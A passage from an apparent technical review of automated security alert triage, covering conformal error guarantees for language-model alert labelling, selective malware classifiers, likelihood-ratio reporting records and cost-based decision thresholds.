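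Something close to the first case happened in Li's experiment. On one dataset, the model Gemma-2 9B labelled only 9.9% of the alerts automatically and got 36.3% of those wrong. These errors made up 3.6% of all alerts, which is within the 5% target. The system could also mislabel every instance of a technique that made up 4% of attacks without breaking the guarantee. Li therefore proposes also requiring the system to automate a minimum share of alerts. If it automates at least 80% and meets the 5% target, at most 6.25% of its automated labels can be wrong on average.

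Li tested six open models on each of three collections of network attacks, giving 18 combinations. With a target error rate of 5%, an average of about 15% of alerts went to analysts and 83.4% received a correct automated label. The method guarantees the target only on average, so individual runs can exceed it, and in 2 of the 18 combinations at least one of five runs did. In 12 combinations, accepting the model's first answer every time would have met the target without the method.

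The guarantee requires the labelled alerts and the new ones to be exchangeable, which roughly means they could have arrived in any order. The guarantee no longer holds if attackers change their methods. When Li set the cut-off on one collection and used it on another, the error rate stayed below 5% in all eight trials, but the share of alerts sent to analysts was unpredictable and reached 95.7% in the worst case.

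This is a much easier task than real triage. Each collection had only two or three techniques, whereas ATT&CK has over 600, and Li left out harmless traffic. The guarantee therefore applies only to alerts already known to be attacks.

In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) tracked ten Android malware classifiers over 30 months of apps, about one in ten of which was malware. The classifiers received new labelled apps every month. The researchers tested some classifiers in several versions, which gave 16 ways of scoring confidence.

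When the classifiers set aside their 400 least certain apps each month, about 12% of arrivals, those apps included at most 31% of the errors. For 9 of the 16 methods, the F1 score was lower on the remaining apps than on the full set, because the classifiers had set aside too many correct detections of malware. Four versions that used conformal methods improved by 6 to 7 points, but they lost accuracy over time about as fast as the classifiers they were built on. The workload also drifted, even though the researchers reset the threshold every month. On three older collections of apps, accuracy fell much less or even rose, so the decline isn't inevitable.

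A system that declines to answer can also leave analysts with most of the work. Chudasama and colleagues' system sent 97.7% of memory copies to analysts, and still sent 95.3% when the researchers switched off every uncertainty check, so it did little triage. A fixed policy that limits which alerts a model may close, like the one Canale tested, is cruder but does not depend on the model's confidence being right.

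### Reporting evidence, alternatives and sources

Forensic practice suggests three additions to an automated verdict: an LR separate from the prior, the alternatives considered, and the source of each item. A record for the earlier burst of mail logins might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Seven logins in three minutes, LR about 9 |
| Alternatives compared | Stolen password; mail program reconnecting |
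| Source | Mail-server log; a second rule that fired reads the same lines |
| Prior | 1% of mail-login alerts, from last year's closed cases |
| Posterior | 8% |
| Action | Investigate, because the threshold is 1% |

A reader who disagrees with the prior can replace it and recalculate the posterior.

Security researchers have barely tested whether such records improve decisions. Chudasama and colleagues report their classifier's LR separately from its precision, which shows that the practice is feasible, but they did not study how analysts used the figures. The evidence for considering alternatives is somewhat better, because Tsegai and colleagues had success with a three-role procedure in which one role argues for a harmless explanation. But that procedure also changed how the model treated empty searches, so the success may not be due to considering alternatives.

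Chudasama and colleagues propose recording where each label in a dataset came from, which computer and capture it describes, and which security programs were running at the time. They have not yet filled in these fields for any dataset. The experiment with the count-once instruction showed that source labels alone are not enough, so a useful record would also include how two reports from one source are related, for instance that one was copied from the other.

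Operators may object that they need to know whether to close an alert, and that an LR doesn't tell them. The reply is that the decision also depends on costs, which someone can set separately. The costs give the threshold for the posterior, such as the 1% in the record above if a missed attack is 99 times as costly as a false alarm:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

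Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, tested recalibration combined with a lower alert threshold on a public collection of network records. They assumed that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 1/11, or 9.1%. For one of their two classifiers, they recalibrated the scores with isotonic regression and lowered the threshold from 50% to 9.1%. Missed attacks fell from 27,400 to 77, while false alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007. The weighted total of errors, with each missed attack counted as ten false alarms, fell by 93%.

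The experiment changed the scores and the threshold together, so it can't show how much calibration contributed. Lowering the threshold alone might have achieved most of the gain. A further safety rule, which escalated alerts with a probability between 45% and 55%, had no effect because those alerts were already above the 9.1% threshold. The study also simulated the analysts' decisions. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a trial with 40 participants but left it for future work.

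Separate thresholds also let a team use one posterior to decide on different actions. At 8%, the team might reasonably read more logs but not lock the user's account, since locking out an innocent user is worse than wasting a few minutes of an analyst's time.

The objection has more force when nobody knows the prior. The system can then report the prior at which the decision would change. With an LR of 9 and a threshold of 1%, investigating is worthwhile if more than about one such alert in 900 is an attack, and an experienced analyst may be able to judge that without knowing the exact rate. By the same calculation, if the evidence against a group has an LR of 17, someone who wants to be 95% sure before publicly accusing it needs a prior of at least 53%, so the group must already have been more likely than not to be responsible.
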